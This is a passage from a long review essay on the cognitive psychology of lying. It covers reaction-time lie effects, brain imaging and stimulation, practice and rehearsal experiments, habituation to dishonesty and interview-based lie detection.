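An anonymous reviewer pointed out a further problem with how Debey and colleagues formed the groups. A student can have a small lie effect by chance, because a few very slow truthful answers pull the average gap down. Those answers all land in the slowest quarter, so the line for the "good" liars may bend downwards even if nobody is inhibiting anything. Debey and colleagues simulated the experiment without inhibition, and the last part of the line fell in 24% of the simulations. They accepted that such an artefact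 was plausible.

They then repeated the analysis using the logarithms of the response times, which reduced the figure to 9%, and found falling lines in both halves of the real data. This helps less than it seems, because logarithms compress long times. In the table, the gap for students with large lie effects grows from 294 to 363 milliseconds but shrinks as a proportion of the response time.

The experiment did not measure people's inhibitory skills separately from the lie effect, so the delta plots are only suggestive. Debey and colleagues suggest that future studies form the groups with an independent test of inhibition. *The Role of Cognition in Dishonest Behavior*, a review, nevertheless cites this work as showing that people with better inhibitory skills are better at lying.

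### Brain activity during lies

In the first Sheffield Lie Test, Spence and colleagues also scanned people's brains and found more activity in regions involved in mental control when people lied as instructed. Many similar studies followed, mostly using functional MRI, which tracks changes in blood oxygen as an indirect sign of brain activity.

*The contributions of prefrontal cortex and executive control to deception* (Christ, Van Essen and colleagues, 2009) combined the results of brain-imaging studies of lying. It tested whether the locations of peak activity in those studies clustered more closely than expected by chance, and compared the clusters with those for working memory, inhibition and task switching. Thirteen regions in the prefrontal cortex, the front part of the brain, were more active during lies, and people typically use 10 of them for at least one of those three abilities.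 A later analysis of the same kind, *Meta-analytic connectivity modelling of deception-related brain regions*, identified seven regions across the whole brain and reported that they matched earlier findings well.

The overlap fits the idea that liars hold back the truth but doesn't establish it, because each of these regions does more than one job. Activity in a region that helps with inhibition may also mean that the person has recognised something important. Matthias Gamer and colleagues tested this by having people memorise a banknote and a playing card and then press a button whenever any picture appeared. Nobody lied, but the memorised items produced more activity in some of the prefrontal regions that earlier studies had linked to lying. In many lie experiments, people lie about an object they chose or stole earlier, so memory could explain part of the difference in brain activity between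 lying and telling the truth.

*Novel Approaches and Cognitive Neuroscience Perspectives on False Memory and Deception* compared lies about a list of words with false memories, in which people wrongly believe that a word was on the list. Both produced more prefrontal activity than true memories, and the study found no difference between them. Someone with a false memory has no truth to hold back, so the extra activity can be explained without suppression.

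Electrodes on the scalp can track the brain's response to a question millisecond by millisecond, which a scanner is too slow to do. Much of this research measures the P3, a wave that typically appears about a third of a second after a person sees something. The wave grows when the person recognises something significant and shrinks when the task takes mental effort. *A meta-analysis of the P3 amplitude in tasks requiring deception* combined 77 results and found signs of both effects. In legal settings, such as hiding knowledge of a crime, recognition had the stronger effect and the wave grew. Active lying made it shrink, which suggests effort, but that effort could come from inventing the lie as easily as from holding back the truth.

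### Disrupting the brain to see whether lying suffers

If a brain region holds back the truth, interfering with it should change how well people lie. The main candidate is the right inferior frontal gyrus, a strip of cortex behind the temple that is active when people stop themselves from responding. *Right inferior frontal gyrus activation as a neural marker of successful lying* linked activity in this region to how successfully people lied while holding other information in mind.

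For *Does the inferior frontal sulcus play a functional role in deception?* (2012), Verschuere, Schuhmann and Sack used magnetic pulses to temporarily disrupt this region. According to Debey and colleagues, the participants lied as well as before in a reaction-time test. This is evidence against the region being essential for lying, although other regions may have taken over its role.

Other researchers have passed a weak electric current through the scalp, with contradictory results. *Both High Cognitive Load and Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation* cites a meta-analysis of four such experiments on deception that found an average effect of almost zero (d = −0.06). The experiments used different currents, brain areas and kinds of lie, so effects in opposite directions may have cancelled out.

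The same work reports a larger experiment, with 113 students in the final sample. They lied or told the truth about general-knowledge statements and memorised the last word of each one while a current ran through their left or right inferior frontal cortex. The control group received the current for only 30 seconds. When the memory task was within their capacity, the control group always told the truth when instructed to, and lied 89% of the time when instructed to. With one type of current on the right side, students lied when instructed to at almost the same rate, 91%, but told the truth when instructed to 90% of the time.

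The current impaired honesty and left lying unchanged, which is the reverse of what a simple suppression theory predicts. But the result is fragile. The full analysis showed no reliable effect, and the difference came close to significance (p = 0.06) only after the researchers looked at the data and narrowed the comparison to three of the five groups. Researchers also cannot predict well whether a given current will help or hinder a mental ability. The stimulation studies therefore neither clearly support the suppression theory nor refute it.

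### When the lie comes first

Almost all of this evidence comes from people who lied on command. Williams and colleagues found a smaller gap between lying and truth-telling times when people chose whether to lie, mostly because their truthful answers were slower. In one experiment, people took 708 milliseconds to tell the truth by choice and 669 on command, while their lies took about the same time either way. They suggest that someone who is choosing has both answers in mind, so an honest person has to suppress the lie just as a liar has to suppress the truth. If so, people suppress whichever answer they have considered and rejected, whether it is true or false.

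Chosen lies can still take mental effort, even though the time gap is smaller. *Novel Approaches and Cognitive Neuroscience Perspectives on False Memory and Deception* cites a poker experiment in which players who deceived spontaneously showed more prefrontal activity than people who lied on instruction. Unlike a participant following coloured labels, a bluffing player has to judge her opponent and decide when to bluff.

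Temptation can also change which response comes first. A customer who pays with a $5 note and gets change for a $20 note may have a first impulse to keep the money. Köbis et al. (2019), in *Intuitive Honesty Versus Dishonesty*, pooled 73 experiments, with 12,711 participants, in which people could gain by being dishonest. Each experiment pushed some participants to rely on intuition, for instance by hurrying them, tiring them or making them memorise a long number. These participants should cheat less than the others if their first impulse is to be honest, and more if it is to cheat.

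Whether intuition increased cheating seemed to depend on who would lose out. When the victim was abstract, such as a research budget, relying on intuition raised the odds of cheating by 46%. If 40 people in 100 would normally cheat, about 49 would when relying on intuition. When the victim was a specific person, such as another participant, intuition made no significant difference. Köbis et al. suggest that an impulse to be considerate may then cancel out the impulse to cheat.

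However, only 16 of the experiments had a specific victim, and the difference between the two kinds of victim was of borderline statistical significance (p = 0.052). Results also varied widely. Even with an abstract victim, Köbis et al. expect 95% of experiments to fall between less than half and about five times the normal odds of cheating. We can therefore infer little from the average about any particular temptation, but it does show that honesty is not everyone's first impulse in every situation.

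People also differ in how much control honesty seems to require. *Patterns of neural activity associated with honest and dishonest moral decisions* (2009) scanned people who could win money by lying about how accurate their predictions had been. Some reported improbably high accuracy, which revealed cheating in the group as a whole. The honest participants showed no extra activity in control regions when they passed up the chance to cheat, compared with trials that offered no such chance, so they were apparently not resisting anything. The dishonest participants showed extra activity both when they cheated and when they refrained. For them, honesty as well as lying seemed to require control, although the earlier warning about inferring a mental process from an active region applies here too.

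Even so, the customer at the till might immediately want to keep the money and still think of the $5 note before telling the cashier "a twenty". There is good evidence that the truth is usually the first thing that comes to mind when someone asks a factual question. The evidence that people must then actively suppress it is weaker, and only some people choose honesty by default, and only when faced with some temptations.

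Whether the truth comes to mind first may depend on circumstances. Williams and colleagues think people take longer to answer when they depart from what is normal in a situation, so the honest answer might be the slower one in a poker game or an interrogation. Debey and colleagues note that their students had not practised their lies extensively. Someone who has given the same false answer often enough might recall it directly, without first recalling the truth. If so, a practised liar taking their test should do better with the false answer on the screen than with the true one, the opposite of the students' result.

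## Training experiments: how practice and repetition make lying easier

Two experiments from 2005 suggested that practice does little to make lying as easy as telling the truth. In *Differential effects of practice on the executive processes*, Johnson, Barnhardt and Zhu (2005) had people memorise words and later say, truthfully or falsely, whether they recognised them. People gave each kind of answer in two blocks of 145 trials. They lied faster in the second block, but their truthful answers sped up slightly more, which widened the gap in response time. A brain signal thought to reflect how closely people monitor their own responses weakened with practice at telling the truth but not with practice at lying. Johnson and colleagues predicted that even thousands of practice trials would probably not completely remove the extra difficulty of lying.

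In *Practice Effects Workload and Reaction Time*, Vendemia and colleagues had people lie and tell the truth about themselves in three separate sessions. People were slower when lying than when telling the truth, and this difference stayed the same throughout. *Learning to Lie* points out that the difference in errors shrank, so practice may have helped a little.

Later experiments found larger changes. In *The Ease of Lying*, Verschuere, Spruyt and colleagues gave 63 students a Sheffield Lie Test, in which the colour of the answer labels tells people whether to lie. Everyone lied on half of the 72 test trials. Another 72 filler trials were mixed in, on which one group always lied, another always told the truth, and a control group did each half the time. The students who mostly told the truth had a much larger lie effect in reaction time (d = 2.57) than the control group (0.77). Those who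 mostly lied had a smaller one (0.36), but their difference from the control group could be due to chance (p = 0.12). They also made slightly more errors when telling the truth than when lying, the reverse of the usual pattern, but this too could be chance (p = 0.09). The experiment therefore supports the claim that frequent honesty makes lying harder more strongly than the claim that frequent lying makes it easier.

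Hu, Chen and Fu (2012), in *A Repeated Lie Becomes a Truth?*, found the clearest improvement. They asked 48 people to pretend to be someone else by pressing "other" for their own name, birth date and hometown and "self" for a stranger's. One group then learned that slow answers could give them away, and practised lying as fast as they could for 360 trials. Their lie effect fell from 109 to 16 milliseconds, no longer distinguishable from zero. A second group got the same explanation but no practice, and their lie effect fell from 112 to 63 milliseconds. The lie effect did not change in a control group that spent the time on an unrelated task. Trying harder therefore removed a good part of the delay, and practice removed most of the rest.

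### Why the experiments disagree

Johnson and colleagues had the same people alternate between blocks of lies and blocks of truths. *Learning to Lie* argues that telling the truth in one block may have undone any benefit of lying in the previous one. Vendemia's participants lied on exactly half of the trials, so they practised honesty as much as lying. The control groups in the later experiments also lied on half of the trials, and their lie effects hardly changed either.

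Hu and colleagues suggest another reason is that people in the earlier experiments repeated the task without trying to improve. That may have contributed, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because the students in *The Ease of Lying* were not told to get better at lying and the mix of lies and truths still affected them.

Lukács and Matsuda (2025), in *No practice effect on the classification accuracy*, found that practice did not change how accurately the reaction-time version of the Concealed Information Test identifies people who recognise a hidden detail. This fits the same pattern, because most answers in that test are honest, so someone who takes it repeatedly practises telling the truth far more than lying.

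### Practising some lies but not others

*Learning to Lie* (2012) tested whether the benefit of frequent lying lasts after the practice ends and extends to new lies. Forty-two students answered 72 yes-or-no questions about their day, such as whether they had bought a newspaper. The researchers divided the questions into two sets of 36.

The experiment began with everyone lying on half of the trials in both sets. During training, 14 students always lied on the first set, another 14 always told the truth on it, and the remaining 14 did each half the time. All 42 still lied on half of the trials in the second set, so the first group lied on 75% of all training trials and the second group on 25%. In the final test, everyone again lied on half of the trials in both sets.

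I'll call the first set the practised questions and the second set the other questions.

 The lie effects, in milliseconds, were:

| Lies during training | Other questions: start | Other questions: training | Other questions: final test | Practised questions: start | Practised questions: final test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 222 | 53 | 180 | 111 | 24 |
| 50% | 148 | 145 | 171 | 226 | 131 |
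| 25% | 163 | 239 | 127 | 189 | 269 |

On the other questions, the lie effect of the frequent liars fell from 222 to 53 milliseconds during training. They had not practised these lies any more than anyone else, so lying often seemed to have made lying easier in general. But the benefit disappeared when they went back to lying half the time, and the lie effect rose to 180 milliseconds. On the practised questions, their lie effect was only 24 milliseconds in the final test, compared with 269 for the students who had practised telling the truth. Practice seems to have made particular lies easy without lastingly improving the students' ability to lie in general.

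The conclusion that the benefit did not spread is fairly convincing, because the same students showed a large change during training and almost none afterwards. The evidence that practice made particular lies easier is weaker than the 24 milliseconds suggests. The frequent liars' lie effect on those questions fell by 87 milliseconds, from 111 to 24, but the control group's fell by 95 without any extra practice at lying. The groups differ mainly because the lie effect grew by 80 milliseconds among students who had practised telling the truth. A test of whether the groups changed by different amounts was significant for errors but inconclusive for reaction times (p = 0.11).

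With only 14 students in each group, chance also plays a large part. Before training, the frequent liars' lie effect was twice as large on one set of questions as on the other, although they had treated both sets the same way until then. The training was also light, since each practised question came up only six times. Hu and colleagues had people repeat each lie dozens of times, and the practised group improved while the control group did not. This is stronger evidence that practice makes particular lies easier. But they tested only the practised facts, so their experiment cannot show whether the skill carries over to other lies.

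A suspect who has told the police, a lawyer and a judge that he was at home may find that lie easy by the time of the trial, but the repetition helps him little with a question nobody has asked him before. The same distinction between rehearsed and new lies applies to an AI model, because training is a form of practice.

### Why lying often helps only for a while

The temporary benefit may have little to do with skill at lying. People who mostly lie seldom have to switch from telling the truth to lying, and switching slows people down. Frequent lying also keeps the goal of lying in mind, while people who mostly tell the truth may lose track of it, a lapse psychologists call goal neglect. *Lying and executive control* (2012) tried to produce goal neglect by making people wait five to eight seconds between questions instead of a fifth of a second, so that their attention would drift. The longer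 wait increased the lie effect.

*When deception becomes easy* (2015) tested both explanations. In its first experiment, 121 students again lied on about 25%, 50% or 75% of trials, but lies and truths strictly alternated on the trials that were analysed, so every group switched between them equally often. The frequent liars no longer had a smaller lie effect in reaction time (88 milliseconds, against 95 in the control group and 57 among those who mostly told the truth). Their lie effect in errors was still smaller, at 1.5 percentage points compared with 7.2 for those who mostly told the truth. Switching can therefore explain the reaction times but not the errors.

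The second experiment, with 68 students, tested goal neglect. On half the trials, the word LIE or TRUTH appeared for a second before the question. The frequent liars had a lie effect of only 16 milliseconds without this reminder, but 166 milliseconds with it, about the same as in the control group.

The reminder brought the lie effect back because it sped up the frequent liars' truthful answers, from 1,590 milliseconds to 1,432, while hardly changing the speed of their lies (1,607 without it and 1,598 with it). Among the students who mostly told the truth, it sped up lies by 179 milliseconds but not truthful answers. People were slow to give whichever kind of answer they rarely had to give, and the reminder reduced that delay. It also gave them time to prepare to switch between lying and telling the truth, so the experiment cannot fully separate goal neglect from switching.

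A small lie effect in someone who lies often can therefore mean that they have become slower at telling the truth as well as faster at lying. The result also suggests that rare lies may be especially hard. The embezzling accountant is honest for most of the day, like the students who mostly told the truth, so she should be slowest when answering an unexpected question about a missing payment. Knowing when the auditors are coming would serve as a reminder.

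### Practising something other than lying

If lying requires holding back a first response, practising that in a different task might make people better at lying. Mazzuca, Benassi and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Assessing the impact of previous experience on lie effects*. They had 64 students lie or tell the truth about statements such as "Bees produce ricotta." Between two rounds of this, one group spent 150 trials pressing the key on the opposite side from a square. The other groups pressed the key on the same side as the square, responded to its colour, or rested for five minutes.

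The lie effect fell by 192 milliseconds, from 584 to 392, in the group that had practised pressing the opposite key, by 139 in the colour group and by 121 in the group that rested. Mazzuca and colleagues conclude that the students in the first group had practised overriding an automatic response and carried the skill over to lying. The decreases in the other two groups were not statistically significant on their own, but that does not show they were reliably smaller than the first group's. A fuller statistical model found no reliable difference between the groups in how much their lie effects changed.

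If any skill carried over, it may also be narrower than holding back the truth. The key-pressing task was practice at doing the opposite, and lying in this experiment meant giving the opposite answer. Mazzuca and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Osman and colleagues that found a benefit in the other direction. After practising lies, people were better at naming the ink colour of a word that spelled a different colour. Together, the experiments are weak evidence of a general skill of overriding first responses, but they don't show that this skill would help someone invent an alibi.

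### Rehearsing one story

So far, practice has meant giving many short false answers. People with something serious to hide are more likely to rehearse one story before anyone questions them. This should save a different kind of effort, the work of inventing the lie.

Walczyk, Griffith and colleagues (2013), in *Eye Movements and Other Cognitive Cues to Rehearsed and Unrehearsed Deception*, used a pretend theft to test how rehearsal affects lying. Each of 138 students played a job applicant. When the interviewer left the room, the student searched her desk and stole five dollars. A different person then sat facing the student while recorded questions played, only some of them about the theft. One group told the truth, one lied without preparation, and one lied after three minutes with a list of the nine questions about the theft.

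On questions about the theft that needed more than a yes or no, truth-tellers took 638 milliseconds on average, unprepared liars 881, and rehearsed liars 767. Some people answer faster than others, so Walczyk and colleagues also subtracted each person's time on general questions, which everyone answered honestly. By this measure, the unprepared liars were 279 milliseconds slower than the truth-tellers and the rehearsed liars only 84 milliseconds slower. Three minutes of rehearsal had removed about 70% of the delay, and the remainder could be due to chance. On yes-or-no questions, even the unprepared liars were not reliably slower than the truth-tellers.

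Brain scans also suggest that practice makes lying easier. Hu and colleagues cite a 2003 study in which people told either lies they had rehearsed and memorised or lies they made up on the spot. The rehearsed lies produced less activity in the anterior cingulate cortex, a region active when two responses compete.

Rehearsal had side effects, however. Rehearsed liars used 3.6 words per answer on the theft questions that needed more than a yes or no, compared with 3.0 for unprepared liars and 1.5 for truth-tellers. They also contradicted themselves most often, about 0.6 times per person, though contradictions were rare and the difference between groups was of borderline significance (p = 0.055). Walczyk and colleagues suggest that rehearsed liars had prepared answers about the theft but had not made them fit the rest of the interview. For example, one participant named an envelope when asked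 which one held the money, then denied opening any.

An interviewer can exploit this by asking a question the liar did not expect. *The effect of statement type and repetition on deception detection* describes an experiment by Vrij and colleagues in which interviewers asked liars and truth-tellers to do things such as draw the layout of a place. Liars found this harder than truth-tellers, and the researchers could classify 80% of people correctly from their responses. A liar who has rehearsed "I had lunch at the Italian place with Tom" may not have decided where the door was or which of them faced it, while someone who really had lunch there can usually remember.

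According to Walczyk and colleagues, a barely rehearsed lie can take at least as much effort as an honest answer, because the liar has to search memory for it, while the truth usually comes to mind automatically. They expect extensive rehearsal to make a lie easier than the truth, and cite two experiments from the 1980s in support. In their own experiment, three minutes of rehearsal was not enough to make lying easier than telling the truth.

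### Getting used to being dishonest

Repetition may also make lying feel less uncomfortable. In 2016, researchers at University College London studied this with a task in which people could lie without being told to. Each participant saw photographs of glass jars holding £15 to £35 in pennies and advised a partner on how much each jar held. The partner, who was really an actor, had supposedly seen the jars less clearly and believed that an accurate estimate would benefit them both. In some rounds, the participant secretly earned more if the partner guessed too high.

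The researchers could not ask people how much they were lying, so they also ran rounds in which honest advice paid best. If someone said £20 for a jar in an honest round and £28 for the same jar when exaggeration paid, they were probably exaggerating by £8.

Among 55 participants, exaggeration grew over 60 trials when it benefited the participant, whether it harmed the partner or benefited them too, but not when it would have cost the participant money. In a follow-up with 25 people, participants also exaggerated in rounds that rewarded only the partner, but the amount stayed roughly constant. Boredom or a drift towards higher numbers is therefore an unlikely explanation for the growth, since either should have affected every kind of round.

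Twenty-five of the original participants did the task in a brain scanner. The researchers looked at regions linked to emotion, mainly the amygdala. When people lied for their own benefit at the partner's expense, these regions responded less to each pound of exaggeration as the round went on. A larger drop in this response from one trial to the next tended to precede a larger increase in exaggeration on the following trial.

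The researchers suggest that people lied more because lying bothered them less. This is plausible, but they did not measure how people felt, and the amygdala responds to many things besides discomfort. The link between amygdala activity and later lies is a correlation found in a small group. Nobody in the experiment risked being caught, and a single accusation might have stopped the escalation.

The experiment also measured how much people lied, not how hard they found it. The researchers found no sign that the response to dishonesty weakened in a part of the prefrontal cortex involved in mental control. This was a secondary analysis and cannot rule out a small change, but it suggests that a person can become comfortable with lying without needing less concentration to do it. Discomfort might keep a person from lying at all, whereas concentration affects how well they lie once they have decided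 to.

### Coming to believe the story

Repeating a lie can also change what the liar remembers. *Learning to Lie* cites work by the psychologist Danielle Polage on people who tell the same lies so often that they come to believe them. Polage calls this increase in belief "fabrication inflation". In a 2012 paper, she reported that it grows as people get worse at source monitoring, the ability to tell where a memory came from. A man who has often described a childhood trip to the circus that never happened may picture the elephants clearly and forget that he made them up.

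Believing the story, even partly, would make lying easier in a different way from rehearsal. A rehearsed liar still knows the truth and may have to keep it from slipping out, but someone who half believes the story has less trouble with the truth competing against it. Someone who believes it completely is no longer lying. That would suit a man who only wants to impress people with an invented childhood, but not the embezzling accountant, who has to remember where the money really went to keep hiding it.

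## Interview studies: why the effort of lying barely shows

In timed tests, people take about a tenth of a second longer to lie than to tell the truth, and most people show the delay. In interviews, the delay almost disappears. Part of the difference comes from the use of stopwatches and a different way of calculating the effect size, d. The rest comes from how people talk and how little an interviewer knows about a stranger.

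### What liars do differently

In *Cues to deception* (2003), Bella DePaulo and five colleagues combined 1,338 estimates of how 158 cues relate to lying. A cue is anything about a speaker that an observer could notice or measure, such as a pause, a smile or the number of details in a story. Many cues had only a weak link with lying or none at all. Response time differed between liars and truth-tellers by 0.02 standard deviations (d = 0.02). The median d for 88 of the cues was 0.10, which means that liars and truth-tellers overlap by 96% on a typical cue, as Verschuere, Lin and colleagues (2023) point out in *The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection*.

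A few cues distinguished liars from honest people better. Liars gave fewer details, told less plausible stories, and had higher voices and wider pupils. Mental load may explain the wider pupils, but tension widens pupils too. Liars did not avoid eye contact more than honest people did, although avoiding it was the most commonly named sign of lying in 51 of 58 countries surveyed.

Even the better cues may be weaker than they look. In 2019 the psychologist Timothy Luke used simulations to argue that small studies and selective reporting could have greatly inflated many of the published effects. In a study comparing 20 liars with 20 truth-tellers, a difference has to reach a d of about 0.64 to be statistically significant. If researchers report only the significant cues, every reported effect will be at least that large, however small the true effect is. Testing many cues makes this worse, because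 about eight of 158 cues would reach significance by chance even if none had any link with lying.

People are not good at detecting lies either. A 2006 meta-analysis of 206 studies by Charles Bond and DePaulo found that people classified 54% of statements correctly, when guessing would give 50%. People who judge credibility for a living did no better. In *Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?*, Hartwig and Bond (2011) asked whether observers look for the wrong signs or whether the signs are too weak. Using data on 153 groups of speakers, they compared each cue's correlation with observers' suspicion to its correlation with lying. A correlation of 0 means no link and 1 means a perfect one.

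| Cue | Correlation with suspicion | Correlation with lying |
|---|---|---|
| Slow to answer | 0.18 | about 0 |
| Looks away | 0.28 | 0.05 |
| Gives few details | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Tells an implausible story | 0.47 | 0.11 |
| Seems to be thinking hard | 0.31 | 0.29 |

The correlation with lying in the last row comes from only eight speakers, so it is weak evidence that the effort of lying is visible.

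Across all the cues, the two sets of correlations agreed fairly well. Hartwig and Bond then treated an observer's accuracy as the product of three numbers: how well behaviour predicts lying, how well behaviour predicts the observer's judgements, and how closely the two predictions match. Even an observer who scores a perfect 1 on the last two can be no more accurate than the first allows. The match was very close, so they concluded that people rarely rely on the wrong cues and fail mainly because liars' behaviour reveals so little. People's intuitions are better than their stated beliefs, since whether a speaker looks away affects their judgements less than they think.

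### How many liars a cue can catch

The effect size d can be converted into a share of correct verdicts. Suppose honest people take 1,000 milliseconds on average to answer a question and liars take 1,030. Times in both groups follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 300, so d is 30 / 300 = 0.1. If half the people are lying, an interviewer does best by calling everyone slower than 1,015 milliseconds a liar. This cut-off is half of d away from each average, and the share of people she gets right is

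Φ(d / 2) = Φ(0.05) ≈ 0.52

where Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that falls below a point x standard deviations above its average. She would be right about 52% of the time. If the liars averaged 1,315 milliseconds, d would be 1.05 and she would be right about 70% of the time. With the d of 0.02 that DePaulo and colleagues found for response time, she might as well toss a coin.

The timed tests' d of about 1.05 compares each person with himself, so it doesn't mean the tests could pick out 70% of liars among strangers. For the violent offenders in Verschuere and in ´t Hout's experiment, this d was 0.79. An examiner who had both of a man's average times, and guessed that the slower one belonged to his lies, would be right for about 79% of the men. If she had only one average time from a stranger, she would have to compare it with other men's times. The d for that comparison is about 0.4, and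 she would be right about 58% of the time. A single answer would be even less reliable, because averages smooth out the variation from one question to the next.

Combining several cues helps distinguish lies from truths. Hartwig and Bond (2014), in *Lie Detection from Multiple Cues*, pooled 144 groups of speakers for whom researchers had used statistical equations to predict lying from two or more cues, about 11 on average. They estimated that such an equation would separate lies from truths in new statements with a d of 0.93 and classify about 68% correctly. Equations with more cues did no better than those with fewer. The best single cue in each group was nearly as good as the whole combination, though researchers could identify it only after they knew which statements were lies.

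The 68% is weak evidence that effort is visible, because nearly half of the cues concerned what people said rather than how they said it. An interviewer would also struggle to match that figure, because building an equation requires many statements made in similar circumstances and knowledge of which ones are true.

### Why the effort stays hidden

Several explanations are plausible, and they can all be true at once.

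Innocent people also work at being believed, and if the setting strains them as much as it strains liars, raising the stakes will not make liars stand out. Hartwig and Bond found roughly this pattern, with lying about as predictable in the 16 groups with a strong motive to succeed, mostly made up of people covering up crimes, as in groups with no special motive. Bond and DePaulo had found that highly motivated speakers looked more deceptive whether or not they were lying. However, *Cues to deception* reported clearer cues among motivated liars.

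Honest answers can also be slow because the truth is hard to recall, as it may have been when Brennan and Hutchison asked students for the last name of their father's mother.

Many lies are also short and prepared. DePaulo and colleagues found that planning affected how quickly liars answered (d = 0.20). Brennan and Hutchison's two experiments suggest that even a few seconds of preparation can matter. Students knew before each question whether they would have to lie, and they answered aloud while remembering a pattern of dots. In the first experiment, someone read the question aloud, so students could start inventing a lie before it ended. With an easy pattern, lies took 181 milliseconds longer than truthful answers. In the second, a computer hid the key words until the student's last key press, and the gap was 455 milliseconds. The experiments differed in other ways, so preparation may not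 explain the whole change.

A prepared lie can even be faster than the truth. Brennan and Hutchison cite a 1982 experiment by Dulaney in which participants answered questions about cheating and believed that their university might punish them. They answered faster when they lied, like the smugglers at the virtual airport.

Speakers also control when they pause. People in a timed test are told to answer at once, but in conversation they can say "let me think", repeat the question or start with an easy, true remark while they work out the rest. The effort may then show during the answer instead of in the silence before it. Police interviews provide some evidence for this. Vrij and Mann found that pauses helped distinguish one murder suspect's lies from his truthful statements, and a later study of 16 suspects linked pauses during lies to having to think hard. These samples are small, and speech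 disturbances in general are not reliably associated with lying.

Differences between people can also hide a delay. In Brennan and Hutchison's first experiment, the 181-millisecond gap was small next to the standard deviations of 558 milliseconds for lies and 725 for truthful answers, and many honest students were slower than the average liar. With a gap that size (d of about 0.28), an interviewer comparing strangers would be right roughly 56% of the time. In the second experiment, d was about 0.87 and the interviewer would be right about 67% of the time, so individual differences do not always hide the effect. But those figures come from averages of several answers, timed by a computer, from people who had no chance to prepare.

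An interviewer could remove much of this variation if she knew how long a particular person usually takes to answer truthfully. Walczyk and colleagues used such a baseline in their pretend-theft experiment, and Brennan and Hutchison recommend using one in real interviews, along with many questions of each kind. Suitable questions are hard to find, because a suspect may answer more slowly about a murder than about the weather even if he had nothing to do with the murder. In ordinary speech, it can also be hard to tell when a question has ended and timing should start.

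### Whether listeners notice slow answers

Listeners pay attention to response time, but this does not reliably help them. Three research assistants watched Brennan and Hutchison's recordings and judged each answer true or false. They tended to judge slow answers to be lies, whether or not they were. This made them better at recognising the lies of students who lied slowly, but worse at believing students who told the truth slowly. The effect was modest. In the second experiment, response times explained 5% to 8% of the variation in how easy students were to read. With only three judges, the result may depend on their particular habits.

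Earlier researchers varied the delays directly, which is better evidence that listeners use them. In a 1978 experiment, Kraut edited a recorded interview so that the speaker paused for either one or seven seconds before denying or admitting marijuana use. The long pause made the denial less believable and the admission more believable. Listeners seem to have taken the pause as a sign of thinking and then asked themselves what the speaker might have been thinking about. Baskett and Freedle found that people were suspicious of very fast answers as well as very slow ones.

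Science Focus' *How to actually catch a liar* describes a survey in which some deception experts thought liars take longer to answer, some thought they take less time, and others thought there was no difference. Each group could point to cases that support its view, because response time depends so much on preparation and on the question.

### Making the interview harder

If the difference between liars and truth-tellers is too small to see, an interviewer might try to enlarge it. Vrij and his colleagues hoped to do this by increasing everyone's mental load, as in the timed tests with a second task.

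The best-known method is to ask for the story in reverse order. A woman who claims she went from the office to a restaurant and then to the cinema has to start with the film and work backwards. Interviewers also tell people to keep eye contact or to remember a car's number plate while they talk. Unexpected questions, such as a request to draw the restaurant, instead make preparation less useful.

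Adding cognitive load to interviews has improved lie detection only slightly. Vrij and Leal cite two meta-analyses. In one by Vrij, Fisher and Blank (2017), observers correctly classified 58% of truth-tellers and 63% of liars when interviewers used such methods. In the other, by Mac Giolla and Luke (2021), overall accuracy was about 58%. This is a little above the usual 54%, but an interviewer with that accuracy would still misjudge about two in five people.

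The reverse-order method has also failed an important replication. Vrij and colleagues reported in 2012 that it made lies easier to detect, and another team found support for it in 2013. Brimbal and colleagues repeated the work in 2023, found no benefit, and questioned whether there was enough evidence to train investigators in the method. In their reply, Vrij and Leal accept this practical conclusion, which Vrij had reached himself in 2016. They also admit that the original effects were weak enough that a failed replication was always fairly likely.

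Vrij and Leal still dispute some of what Brimbal and colleagues inferred. The people who told the stories in the earlier experiment were more motivated, and Vrij and Leal argue that this matters most for the honest ones, because recalling an event backwards is hard and an honest person who isn't motivated to try will say little and sound like a liar. They also suspect that the online observers in the new experiment paid too little attention, since nobody checked whether they were attentive. Both objections are reasonable but were made after the fact, and only another experiment that varied motivation and attention could show whether either is right.

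Neequaye's more fundamental objection is that researchers have not specified why lying should be harder. Neequaye argued in 2022 that this vagueness protects the method from severe tests, which the idea would probably fail if it were false. If reverse order does not work in one experiment, a defender can say that the task was too easy, that the participants did not care or that the load affected the wrong mental process. In the second review, Neequaye proposed research questions that might make the idea specific enough to test.

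In Brennan and Hutchison's first experiment, remembering six scattered dots instead of four in a line widened the gap in response time between lies and truthful answers from 181 to 353 milliseconds. The theory predicts a wider gap, but this one grew mostly because truthful answers got faster, which the theory does not predict. In the second experiment, with about twice as many students, the harder pattern made no reliable difference. Brennan and Hutchison suggest that a load may have to interfere with each answer as the person gives it, and that students could have ignored the dots until it was time to recall them. They may be right, but the timed tests with other kinds of load do not give the theory much support either.

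One method that Vrij and Leal consider more promising is to interview two people together. The interviewer stops one in the middle of the story and asks the other to carry on. Honest pairs continued more smoothly, while lying pairs waited longer and more often repeated what their partner had just said. Observers who watched for these three signs were right 76.7% of the time. Liars can agree on a story in advance, but they don't know where the interviewer will interrupt. Interviewers can use the method only when at least two suspects claim to have been in the same place.

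Vrij and Leal's own research has moved on to the idea that honest people tend to tell everything they remember, whereas liars prefer to keep their stories simple. An interviewer can therefore encourage everyone to say more and see who does. Vrij and Leal now ask people to recount events in reverse order for this purpose, because going through a real evening backwards often brings back something new. In their experiments, honest people added more than liars did.

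### Judging detail and nothing else

If liars say less, observers might detect lies better by relying on detail alone. Verschuere and colleagues tested this in nine studies. In two of these, with 338 people in total, some participants judged whether written alibis were true, using any cue they liked, while others rated only how detailed the alibis were. The truth judgements hardly differed between true and false alibis (d = 0.06), but the detail ratings differed a great deal (d = 1.11). Classifying the alibis by their detail ratings was correct 65% to 67% of the time, compared with 50% to 52% for the truth judgements.

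The method also worked in live interviews. Four interviewers questioned 44 people, rated the detail of their accounts from 0 to 10 and believed anyone who scored at least 6. They correctly judged 91% of the honest people and 67% of the liars, or 79% overall. With so few interviewees, the true overall accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 65% to 89%. The choice of cue mattered, since in another study ratings of how much people looked away barely distinguished liars from honest people.

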